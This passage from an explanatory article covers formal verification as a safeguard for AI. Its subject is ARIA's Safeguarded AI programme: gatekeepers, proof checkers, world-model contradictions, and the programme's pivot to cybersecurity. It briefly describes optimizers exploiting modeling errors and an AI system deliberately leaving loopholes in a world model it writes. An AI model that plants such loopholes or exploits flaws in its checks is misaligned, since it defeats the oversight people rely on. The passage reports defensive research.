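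No comparable limit exists for what people may do after reading a message. A model that allows any reaction is sound, but it rules out every message, since any message could then lead to harm. A narrower model depends on claims about psychology that nobody can state with certainty. Ammann, in a reply, does not consider the approach promising for chatbots. One commenter suggests limiting how many bits of information an AI system can send to people, but adds that nobody knows how many would be safe.

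The choice of which claim to verify matters a lot in biology. Ammann's reply proposes certifying that a virus can't infect people by checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells. The virus would pass if none of these pairs could let it into a cell. The test is deliberately broad and would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it still relies on a model of how proteins bind, and an optimizer that designs sequences could search for proteins whose binding the model underestimates.

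Omohundro instead proposes that DNA synthesis machines make only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. The machine then needs no model of human biology, so an optimizer can't exploit errors in such a model to get an unapproved sequence made. The board still has to judge each sequence correctly, and researchers lose quick access to any sequence it has not reviewed.

### When proofs become cheap

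Formal verification used to be limited mainly by the labor of writing proofs. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI has greatly reduced that labor. In a 2025 test on 12,504 formal specifications, which ARIA cites, general-purpose language models wrote code with a valid proof for 82, 44 and 27 percent of the tasks in three different languages. AI provers have become far stronger since then.

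People don't have to trust the AI system that finds a proof, because a small, separate program can check each step. In an interview published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple points out that such a checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests, since a proof must cover every case. The checker can have bugs, which matter more as AI systems send it more proofs.

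The work of writing the model and the specification remains. Ammann (2026) says in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Dickson had argued the same as an objection to the approach, saying that AI would help most with proofs, although the greater challenges come earlier, in modeling and specification.

Proofs that take little effort to produce partly help with modeling, because engineers can verify policies against wider sets of models and more detailed ones, which are more likely to include reality. Engineers can also have an AI system look for surprising consequences of a draft model, as Ammann suggests in reply. Ammann advises against letting AI write the whole model, because the model would then contain the AI system's mistakes, or loopholes the system had left deliberately.

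Stronger provers also make errors in the model easier to exploit. A weak prover can certify only simple policies, such as braking in a straight line, and engineers can test most of the modeling assumptions behind them. With a stronger prover, the search can use complex policies that depend on many more of these assumptions, so there are more errors it can exploit.

The most extreme error in a world model is a contradiction. Suppose the formal description of the care home gives one corridor's length as both 20 meters and 25 meters. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover that finds this one can prove that every route takes less than 20 minutes. The checker will accept the proof because each step is valid. A person writing proofs by hand might never notice the conflict, but a search for the shortest proof could find it quickly. Engineers can prevent this by defining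 the model as an explicit system of states and moves. Such a model can't contradict itself, though it can still be wrong about the world.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is ARIA's £59 million attempt to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple designed the programme, which runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could manage systems such as energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

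The programme has since changed direction. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million award for machine learning research and moved the money to tools for modeling and verification. Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the award was meant to develop. ARIA also dropped the next round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, progress in AI has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk systems might not become openly available.

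Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical advisor. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The thesis also says that as proof search grows, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must be able to understand and audit.

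The change has moved the programme toward the domain where a world model can come closest to being complete, although none of the stated reasons for it concerns model exploitation. Power grids, medical devices and supply chains remain later goals in the thesis.

Much of the work so far has been on foundations. In August 2026, ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active. Together they are meant to produce languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models that soundly overapproximate many kinds of systems. Other teams are building software to store these models and check proofs about them. The work also extends to one physical industry, pharmaceuticals, where a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

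ARIA's cybersecurity call offers £20 million, mostly for three to six teams that will write security software with machine-checked proofs. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and an independent group then spends a week trying to break it. ARIA wants these attacks because a specification may be incomplete and an assumption may fail in use. As of November 2026, ARIA was still accepting proposals and had not announced which teams it would fund. The attacks should give direct evidence, at least for software, of how often a determined search finds something that a proof's assumptions left out.
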